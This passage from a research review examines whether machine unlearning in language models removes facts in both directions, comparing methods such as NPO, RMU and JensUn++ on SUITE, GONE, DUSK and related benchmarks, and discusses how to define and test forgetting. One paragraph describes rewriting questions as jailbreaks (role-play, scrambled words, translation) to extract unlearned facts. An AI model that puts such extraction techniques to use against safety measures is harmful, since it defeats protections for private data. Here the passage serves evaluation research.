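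The strength of the update is another possible cause. Peleg and colleagues tried several learning rates for most methods in the forward-only experiment, but they report reverse scores at only one rate per method. The rate they chose for NPO left 16 percent of the direct answers intact. Roughly doubling the rate reduced that to 4 percent, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 56.7 to 34.7 percent and made most of the model's ordinary answers much worse. NPO's reverse score therefore comes from a model that retained more forward knowledge than the JensUn and JensUn++ models did.

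When the training data included reverse questions, doubling JensUn's learning rate reduced its reverse score from 96 percent to zero. If forward-only training is similarly sensitive, the gap between two methods in the Challenger table could partly reflect the choice of learning rates.

In GONE, learning rates may also explain why NEDS removed more reverse recall than NPO on LLaMA but less on Mistral. The two methods used the same rate on LLaMA, but on Mistral NEDS used one fifth of NPO's rate. But neither the learning rate nor the amount of forward forgetting can explain why NPO reduced reverse recall on Mistral while gradient ascent did not reduce it at all. Gradient ascent used the same rate as NPO and removed the direct answers almost as completely.

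Results also depend on how many weights training can change. Dahal and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, while Peleg and colleagues do not mention using it. In RWKU, NPO lowered the combined score on adversarial questions from 77.7 to 24.8 when it updated the whole model, but only to 69.0 with LoRA. Two studies can therefore get very different results from the same method, which makes it hard to combine SUITE and GONE into a single ranking.

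It would be fairer to train models with each method at several strengths and compare their reverse scores at the same level of forward forgetting. Peleg and colleagues have already trained two to four forward-only versions with every method except JensUn++, so for most methods only the reverse tests are missing.

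## What happens when reverse questions are added to the forget set

If a model can still answer reverse questions about a fact after unlearning, the obvious remedy is to add such questions to the forget set, so that it is trained to forget the fact in both directions. When Peleg and colleagues did this for the Challenger disaster, most of the methods that had previously left reverse answers intact removed all or most of them. But they also changed other parts of the training data, so the reverse questions may not account for all of the improvement.

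### The same remedy in learning

Researchers first used reversed text to help models learn. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once in reverse order. The model still reads from left to right, so in the reversed copy of a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth, his mother's name comes first and the model has to predict "Cruise" at the end.

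The results depended on how the text was divided before it was reversed. Reversing the order of all the words also reverses names, so the model learns to write "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". On made-up pairs of five-word names, this gave 2 percent accuracy on reverse questions, compared with 100 percent when the names stayed intact. With a 7-billion-parameter model and invented celebrities, reversing the order of random chunks of text raised reverse accuracy from 0 to 99 percent when the model had to produce a name, and from 4 to 70 percent when it had to produce a description.

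The gains were smaller for real people. A 1.4-billion-parameter model pretrained partly on reversed text named the child of a celebrity's parent within ten attempts 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for a model trained normally with the same computing power. The model trained on reversed text also averaged 1.8 points lower on standard benchmarks. A model could name the subject of an invented biography 99 percent of the time when given all six details, but almost never when given only the birth date.

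Later work explains why this helps. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a model must be trained to predict the name to answer reverse questions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* found that the same models showed almost no gap between the directions for people's jobs, which were stated in both orders, but a large gap for family relationships, which were stated in only one. Adding reverse questions to a forget set also makes the name a prediction target, but the training lowers the name's probability.

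### Results on the full SUITE corpus

SUITE's full training corpus has 450 forget examples for the Challenger disaster. Each of the 25 facts appears 15 times as a direct question and three times as a reverse question, so only one example in six is reversed. These are the results for the same small Llama model as before:

| Method | Reverse facts known, forward-only training | Reverse facts known, full corpus | Retain questions correct, forward-only training | Retain questions correct, full corpus |
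|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100% | 96% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| NPO | 92% | 0% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% | 24% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| GradDiff | 8% | 0% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

NPO changed most, going from 23 surviving reverse answers to none. PDU still left six, and RMU lost only one of its 25. RMU's loss covers the whole forget text, which always contains the name, in either the question or the answer. A disturbance tied to the name could therefore satisfy much of the objective without stopping the model from producing the name.

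Peleg and colleagues also tried SatImp, SimNPO and UNDIAL on the full corpus, and the models kept at least 56 percent of the reverse answers at every setting. At the strongest UNDIAL setting, the model kept 64 percent, even though it got only 1.2 percent of the retain questions right and scored no better than guessing on MMLU. A model that has lost almost everything else can apparently still produce "Challenger", the answer to nearly every reverse question in this test.

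### What else changed

The forward-only corpus has retain questions about five related subjects. The full corpus adds questions about more distant subjects, the shuttle's earlier history, other uses of the word "Challenger", and general knowledge, as well as unrelated questions that copy the wording of the forget questions. Any of these additions could affect what the model forgets.

Peleg and colleagues also tuned the training settings separately for the two corpora. On the full corpus, GradDiff's learning rate was a tenth of its value on the other corpus, and NPO's retain loss had three times the weight. These settings can matter as much as the data. Raising PDU's learning rate from one millionth to eight millionths on the full corpus reduced its reverse score from 96 percent to zero, but made the model's ordinary answers much worse.

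No experiment in the paper separates these causes. The researchers removed the copied wordings, the general knowledge and the other uses of "Challenger" from the corpus one at a time, but they always kept the reverse questions. They also did this only with JensUn++, which had just one reverse answer left to remove after forward-only training.

Reverse scores also depended on how the forget and retain questions were paired. The full corpus pairs each forget question with a retain question of the same form. In another comparison, the researchers removed this pairing, and reverse scores rose from 24 to 60 percent with PDU and from 0 to 12 percent with NPO, although the forget set still contained reverse questions.

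Even so, the reverse questions probably account for much of NPO's improvement. Its reverse score fell by 92 points, while its direct score fell only from 16 to 8 percent and its retain score barely changed. Extra training on questions about the shuttle's history seems unlikely to make a model stop saying "Challenger". A controlled test would add the reverse questions to the forward-only forget set without changing the retain data or settings.

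### How JensUn++ works

JensUn++ removed every reverse answer on the full corpus and also did least damage to the retain answers. It combines four techniques.

To get a refusal that the model would give naturally, Peleg and colleagues asked Llama about things that don't exist or that nobody could know, such as the currency of "Thalvoria", and took its usual reply. They added "Unfortunately" to the front, making it "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." As in JensUn, the forget loss pulls the model towards the refusal, and the retain loss keeps its other predictions close to the original model's.

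The method then mixes in parts of the old answer. In half of the cases, the refusal comes straight after the question. In the other half, the model first reads the opening i tokens of the forgotten answer and must switch to the refusal from there. For an answer of n tokens, the probability of each length is

$$\pi(i) = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1/i}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} 1/k}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

For a three-token answer, the input includes one token of the answer about 27 percent of the time, two tokens 14 percent and all three 9 percent. If "73" is a single token and the input ends with it, the training target is still "Unfortunately", as it was before the "73". The model therefore learns not to start the answer and not to finish it once started.

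Without these partial answers, the model still revealed 40 percent of the facts on direct and indirect questions and 16 percent on reverse questions, even though the training loss had fallen below one millionth. It had fit the training examples almost perfectly but had not learned to withhold the facts on other questions.

The third technique keeps the two losses in balance. At the start, the model already matches the original on the retain questions, so the forget loss would dominate. JensUn++ measures how strongly each loss pulls on the model's output scores, as gradients g_f and g_r, and rescales the forget loss:

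$$L = \lambda_f \, \alpha \, L_f + \lambda_r \, L_r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\| + \varepsilon},$$

where ε is a very small constant. Multiplying by α makes the forget gradient about as large as the retain gradient. The weights used for Llama, λ_f = 0.33 and λ_r = 1, then hold it to about a third of that size. The rescaling applies only when both losses are above a small threshold, so the forget loss can still move the model at the very start, when the retain loss is zero.

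Finally, JensUn++ pairs forget and retain questions of the same form. For example, it might pair the question about how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart with one about how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. The model can't handle both correctly by refusing every question that begins with "How many seconds after". When the model trains on a retain question, the prompt may also contain a forget question with its refusal, so the model must learn to answer normally straight after a refusal. Peleg and colleagues also used this pairing with the other methods.

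### Four topics in sequence

A harder test made the models unlearn four topics one after another: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship (the court arrangement that gave others control of her affairs). Every topic had 25 facts and its own direct and reverse training questions. These are the shares of reverse facts that the Llama model still knew after all four, with retain scores and the share of gibberish answers to forget questions:

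| Topic | Original model | GradDiff | NPO | PDU | JensUn | JensUn++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger disaster | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Salem witch trials | 96% | 72% | 80% | 60% | 16% | 0% |
| Steve Jobs's illness | 76% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Britney Spears's conservatorship | 92% | 44% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| **All reverse facts** | 91% | 29% | 20% | 18% | 9% | 0% |
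| **Retain questions correct** | 53.2% | 47.4% | 43.3% | 51.8% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| **Gibberish answers** | 0.4% | 84.1% | 25.3% | 79.6% | 77.2% | 0.0% |

All of NPO's surviving reverse answers came from Salem, as did most of PDU's and GradDiff's. On that topic, direct and indirect questions together recovered only 12 percent of the facts from the NPO model and 8 percent from the GradDiff model. The gap between directions had returned even though the forget set contained both directions.

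Peleg and colleagues don't explain why Salem is different. The Salem retain data include questions about places around the world called Salem and about a fire in Salem, Massachusetts, which may have kept the model using the name. But the Challenger retain data also use the shuttle's name, and the Challenger reverse answers disappeared. They also tuned the settings only on the Challenger topic, so the settings may have been a poor fit for Salem. The order of the topics is probably not the reason, because when Llama unlearned all four at once, GradDiff, NPO and PDU each left 92 percent of the Salem reverse answers.

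JensUn++ did nearly as well on two other models, with reverse scores of 1 percent on Ministral 3B and 0 percent on Qwen3.5-9B. Results for other methods varied a good deal. GradDiff's reverse score was 1 percent on Ministral but 53 percent on Qwen. NPO's was 0 percent on Qwen, but the share of retain questions Qwen answered correctly fell from 52.0 to 30.4 percent, so general damage to the model could explain that result.

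The researchers also rewrote the direct questions as typical jailbreaks, using role-play, scrambled words, odd spellings or translation into French or Spanish. These recovered 3 percent of the facts from the Llama model unlearned with NPO, while plain reverse questions recovered 20 percent. The original model also did worse on the jailbreak versions than on the reverse questions (64 percent against 91 percent), but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

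### What later training brings back

With JensUn++, unlearning later topics did not undo the unlearning of earlier ones. After the fourth topic was unlearned, the Llama model's answers revealed nothing about the first three topics and 12 percent of the facts about the fourth.

Peleg and colleagues then tried a stronger test on models that had unlearned all four topics at once. They fine-tuned each model on the retain questions from its own unlearning data, with the ordinary next-token loss. None of those questions asks for a forgotten fact. On Llama, the shares of facts known changed as follows:

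| Method | Reverse, before | Reverse, after | Direct or indirect, before | Direct or indirect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 23% | 46% | 17% | 28% |
| NPO | 26% | 33% | 14% | 25% |
| PDU | 46% | 52% | 31% | 32% |
| JensUn | 0% | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

GradDiff's reverse score doubled. Since the new training did not state the forgotten facts, the model must have retained some of the information behind those answers. But the extra training on related names may have helped it guess, especially where many reverse questions share one answer.

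The JensUn++ result on Ministral is harder to attribute to guessing. Before the extra training, the model revealed no facts in either direction. Afterwards, it revealed 21 percent of them on direct and indirect questions, whose answers are specific details, but only 2 percent on reverse questions. JensUn++ had therefore suppressed at least some of the facts without erasing them. The effect on reverse answers lasted longer, perhaps because so many of them begin with the same few names.

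No one has run this test on the forward-only models. It would show whether the reverse answers that JensUn++ removed as a side effect come back more easily than those it trained the model not to give.

### Erasing a second association or blocking a second kind of question

If a model stores each direction separately, it makes sense that unlearning has to target both. But the same result would follow if the reverse questions merely taught the model to refuse another kind of question. In that case, forward-only training may block questions that name the Challenger, and reverse training may also block questions that ask which shuttle it was.

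SUITE's indirect questions, which ask for the property without naming the shuttle, help to distinguish these explanations, because neither corpus includes them in training. A model with only those two blocks should still answer them. The table shows how many more facts came out when the researchers added indirect questions to the direct ones:

| Method | Full corpus: direct | Full corpus: direct or indirect | Added by indirect questions | Added after forward-only training |
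|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 8% | 68% | 60 points | 76 points |
| PDU | 12% | 20% | 8 points | 12 points |
| NPO | 8% | 12% | 4 points | 12 points |
| GradDiff | 4% | 4% | 0 points | 12 points |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |

RMU behaves as the blocking account predicts. With the other methods, indirect questions revealed at most two more facts, so a block on only the two trained kinds of question can't fully explain their results.

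However, the indirect questions are not entirely new to the model. Peleg and colleagues' instructions use the same summary of the disaster for many of the reverse questions and for the descriptions in the indirect ones. A model that has learned to refuse questions mentioning a shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds into its flight may also refuse an indirect question that uses this description. The low scores could therefore result from the model refusing questions that describe the disaster.

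JensUn and JensUn++ avoided this problem in the forward-only test, where every forget question named the shuttle and their indirect scores were already zero. But both models also failed every question about the shuttle's other history, so they may have been refusing all questions about the shuttle. With the full corpus, JensUn++ answered 36 percent of the history questions, compared with 44 percent for the original model, and still revealed none of the 25 facts in any form. It was therefore not refusing everything about the shuttle, but it may still have been refusing everything about the disaster.

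A better test of unlearning would train on direct questions for every fact but on reverse questions for only half of them. One of Golovneva and colleagues' experiments used a similar design for learning. The training data reversed half of the made-up pairs, and a model trained normally still could not reverse any of the others. In the unlearning test, the other half of the reverse answers should survive if unlearning removes each association separately, but disappear if it blocks a kind of question. SUITE's Challenger questions can't distinguish these two cases, because a model that learns not to say "Challenger" for half of the facts will probably not say it for the rest. The test needs facts with different answers, like the Wikidata facts in GONE.

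## When a reverse answer should count as part of the forgotten fact

Researchers disagree about whether a model that has unlearned a fact should also fail the reverse question. Some define the fact as a relation between two things, and consider it forgotten only if no question can elicit it. Others aim to remove only the answer to one kind of question, and object that removing more destroys knowledge the model should keep. A high score on reverse questions can therefore count as a failure under the first definition but a success under the second.

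### A fact as a relation

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) includes the reverse question in what a model should forget. A model that unlearns the answer to "Who is the son of Prince Charles?" should also no longer answer "Prince Charles" when asked who Prince William's father is.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give this view an exact form, which they call deep unlearning. They represent what a model knows as a set of facts K, with a set R of logical rules for deriving facts from other facts. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that follows from it under the rules. If unlearning removes the facts in U, it has deeply unlearned a target fact k only if

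$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R),$$

which means that the remaining facts no longer imply k. A minimal deep unlearning set is a choice of U that meets this condition and contains nothing unnecessary: if the model kept any part of it, k would follow again. A target can have several such sets.

Suppose that a model knows four facts about an invented family:

1. Camila's child is Wyatt.
2. Wyatt's mother is Camila.
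3. Camila's husband is Xavier.
4. Wyatt's father is Xavier.

The target is fact 1. Fact 2 implies it directly, because a person's mother has that person as a child. Facts 3 and 4 together also imply it, under a rule that a father's wife is the child's mother. This rule ignores stepmothers. The minimal sets of facts to remove are therefore {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}. Both include fact 2, the reverse fact, because it implies the target by itself. Under this definition, a method always fails if it leaves a reverse fact that the rules connect to the target.

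Wu and colleagues score a method by the share of a minimal set it removes, using whichever minimal set gives the highest score. They call this score recall, but I call it coverage here to avoid confusion with recalling an answer. Removing only fact 1 gives a coverage of one third, and removing facts 1 and 2 gives two thirds. They also measure accuracy, the share of all other facts that the model keeps.

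In one study, researchers fine-tuned four models on 700 facts about 100 invented people, then tried to unlearn 55 family facts, one at a time, with four methods. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little other damage. But no method reached 0.8 on both coverage and accuracy with any model. The best accuracy at a coverage of at least 0.8 was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama2-7B. At that accuracy, the model loses roughly 160 other facts when it forgets one.

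None of the four methods used a retain loss, which might have reduced the damage. The questions also name both people and ask how they are related, as in "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?" The model never has to produce a name, so the experiment doesn't measure reverse recall.

### Scoring connected facts

Later work applied the same idea to facts that models had learned in pretraining. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) used a database built largely from Wikipedia to choose 200 facts that each of two models knew. After unlearning, they looked for chains of up to three facts that still connected the unlearned fact's subject to its object. Another language model then judged, on a scale from 0 to 5, how strongly those facts supported the unlearned one.

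Counting the connected facts lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20 percent in most of the 40 settings, and by more than 30 percent in over half. Some of these drops started from scores near zero, such as one from 0.006 to 0.001. The judge also accepted weak inferences. One model seemed to have forgotten that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but the judge inferred it from the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns the building. These facts suggest the answer but do not prove it, so this standard is broader than one based on logical rules.

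Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, measured what it costs to remove the supporting facts as well. They used 100 facts about Harry Potter characters and two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. One forget set contained only the targets, and another added every supporting fact they had found. The third added a minimum cut, the cheapest group of supporting facts that breaks every chain, where removing a fact costs more if the model is more confident of it. For example, a model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from two facts about their father, but removing either one breaks that chain. These are the results for NPO with a retain loss:

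| Facts unlearned | Qwen: chains weakened | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: chains weakened | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

The minimum cut worked well on Qwen. On Gemma it did much less damage than removing everything, but it also left the chains much stronger.

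A high score for weakened chains can mean that the model is broken, because a chain gets the maximum score if the model answers any question about it wrongly. When gradient ascent removed all the supporting facts from Gemma, the chain score was 1.000, but no nearby answer stayed the same and the score on a reasoning test fell to zero.

### A fact as one answer to one question

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that a request to forget "knowledge" has no natural boundary. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it must also forget that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. Yoon and colleagues regard the scope of such requests as a policy choice, and would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing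 the influence of specified training data.

Such a policy can be very broad. *Cortex* (2026) includes instructions that tell a model to deny any knowledge of ten famous people, including King, and of their works, quotes, life events and anything else directly related to them. Under that policy, answering "Who wrote *The Shining*?" is a failure, even if nobody has listed the question.

A broad target is especially hard to test when many subjects share an object. Édith Piaf, for example, is only one of many correct answers to "Who was born in Paris?" Jeon and colleagues warn that swapping a fact's subject and object may not produce a valid reverse question. Suppose a model knows 1,000 people born in Paris and names one at random. It will fail to name Piaf 99.9 percent of the time if it remembers her birthplace and every time if it has forgotten, so a failure barely helps distinguish the two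 cases.

Suppressing her name more broadly could leave the model unable to say who sang "La Vie en rose", which nobody asked it to forget. Some evidence suggests that such damage falls mainly on closely related knowledge. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that, among examples a model should have kept, the model's answers changed most on those whose internal representations were closest to the forget set. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* gives the example of Jaime Vasquez, an invented true crime author in TOFU who was not in the forget set. A model retrained without the forget set still gave true crime as Vasquez's genre, but one unlearned with NPO gave only "fiction".

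### What a retrained model would answer

Comparison with a retrained model offers a way to settle some of these disputes. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) calls retraining on the remaining data the gold standard. If D is the training data and F is the part to forget, the requirement is

$$\text{Dist}\big(\text{unlearned model},\ \text{model trained on } D \setminus F\big) \leq \tau,$$

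where Dist is a chosen measure of how much the two models differ and τ is the largest difference allowed. (Training involves chance, so the formal version compares the distributions of models that the two procedures produce.) The right score on a reverse question is therefore whatever the retrained model would get, which may be well above zero. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model can still answer questions about the deleted data if other documents contain the same information. A correctly unlearned model should then answer them too.

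Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DUSK*, tested this with five documents about 120 invented professors. Sixty professors appeared in all five documents, and each document also described 12 who appeared nowhere else. The researchers trained a model on everything, then had it unlearn one document. These are its scores for word overlap with the right answers:

| Model | Facts only in the deleted document | Facts also in the other documents |
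|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 |
| Unlearned, range over nine methods | 24.3–55.1 | 33.5–74.0 |

Every method kept too much of the information it was meant to remove, and also damaged too much of the rest. The stopping rule guaranteed some damage, because training continued until the score on facts found only in the remaining documents fell below 70. But the rule doesn't explain why, with most methods, facts found in both the deleted and the remaining documents suffered more than those facts did.

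DUSK asks about professors' attributes, so it does not test the reverse direction, but the same reasoning applies. A retrained model that had read about a professor in four other documents could have learned to identify her from her office number. If an unlearned model could still do so, that would not show that unlearning had failed.

This standard gives a definite answer only if the developer says which documents to delete. The Challenger forget set is a list of questions and doesn't specify what a retrained model's training data would include. If retraining left out only sentences that put the shuttle's name before the 73 seconds, the model could learn the reverse answer from the remaining sentences. If it left out every account of the disaster, the model should fail in both directions. TOFU avoids this problem because its fictional authors appear only in the fine-tuning data, so leaving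 out an author's data removes everything the model could have learned about that author.

*Erasing Without Remembering* uses real facts to compare unlearned models with a retrained model, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned without the forget set. On the paper's reversed-relation data, the retrained model scored 50.4 for word overlap, while the unlearned models scored between 77.0 and 96.8. The retrained model may have learned some of the answers in pretraining, so a score of zero would have been the wrong goal for unlearning. However, the paper prints the same figures for the retrained model on a different dataset, about aliases, so one of the two rows may be a mistake.

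### A patient and a novelist

Suppose a clinic's records leak into a model's training data, and one record says that a woman in a small town has Huntington's disease. No other document mentions her diagnosis. A developer trains the model to refuse when someone asks about the woman's health, but the model still gives her name when asked who in the town has the disease.

This is a failure under both deep unlearning and the retrained-model standard. The reverse answer may also do more harm than the forward one, because an insurer or a blackmailer could use the reverse question to find the woman, while anyone asking the forward question must already have her in mind.

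Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, argue that privacy claims require testing the different ways to reach the same information, which they call access paths. In their example, a model that had unlearned facts in English passed a forgetting test in English, Spanish and Italian but failed it in Hindi script. Their experiment covers languages and scripts, but a reverse question also fits their definition of an access path.

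The two standards give different results if a newspaper has reported, without naming her, that the town's only pharmacist has the disease. The model could combine this with public information about who the pharmacist is. Deep unlearning would require the model to lose one of those facts, but the retrained-model standard would let it keep both because neither came from the clinic's records.

Suppose a publisher asks a developer to remove an unlicensed copy of *The Shining* from a model's training data. Afterwards, the model still answers "Stephen King" when asked who wrote the book. Reviews, library catalogues and encyclopedias all name him as the author, so a model retrained without the copy would give the same answer. The reverse answer should survive, and losing it would be collateral damage. Keeping it would count as a failure only if the developer had adopted a broader policy, such as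 the one in *Cortex*.

The two cases suggest that the unlearning target should depend on the purpose of the request. If the aim is to keep a link between a person and a property secret, the target should include both directions. If the aim is to remove a document's influence, the target should include the reverse answer only if the model depended on that document for it.

### What a fair reverse test needs

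A reverse question should have exactly one right answer, and finding it should require the property being tested. GONE shows that a description added to make the answer unique may identify the entity by itself. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* uses one language model to check that each multi-step question depends on the intended facts, and another to reject questions with several valid answers. A tester could also ask each reverse question with the forgotten property deleted. If the model still gives the right name, the question doesn't test that property.

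The original model must also have been able to answer the reverse question. Many checks of prior knowledge would miss this. *Confess What You Know* (2026) generates "competency questions" that name the entity and ask for the property, so they cover only the forward direction. Wei and colleagues ask whether a complete fact is true, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the options. They accept a fact if the model chooses "yes" and its uncertainty is no more than one bit:

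$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i \leq 1,$$

where p_i is the probability of each option. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49 would pass. This is a lenient test of recognition, and the reversal curse means that a model can pass it and still be unable to recall the name.

A model will sometimes guess a fact it has never seen. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model trained without TOFU's forget set still gave correct information in a considerable share of its answers about the missing authors. Invented data can make guessing easier. When Jeung and colleagues first generated their professors, GPT-4 gave almost 40 percent the same graduation year, 2010, so they rewrote their instructions. The Challenger questions have a similar weakness when asked in reverse, since nearly all of them share one answer.

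A retrained model's score is the best guessing baseline, because it also includes what the model could legitimately learn elsewhere. If a₀, a_u and a_r are the reverse scores of the original, unlearned and retrained models, then

$$\frac{a_u - a_r}{a_0 - a_r}$$

is the share of the removable knowledge that remains. The same formula works for forward questions. For facts found only in DUSK's deleted document, it gives 24 percent for gradient ascent and 63 percent for RMU. If a₀ is close to a_r, the questions cannot show whether unlearning worked.

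Finally, the test needs related questions that the model should still answer, including some whose answer is the same name. For the patient, one might ask who runs the town's pharmacy. If the model fails to give her name, it has suppressed the name and not just its link to the disease. *PreUnlearn* (2026) measures damage separately on closely related passages and on passages from other subjects, and a reverse test could do the same.
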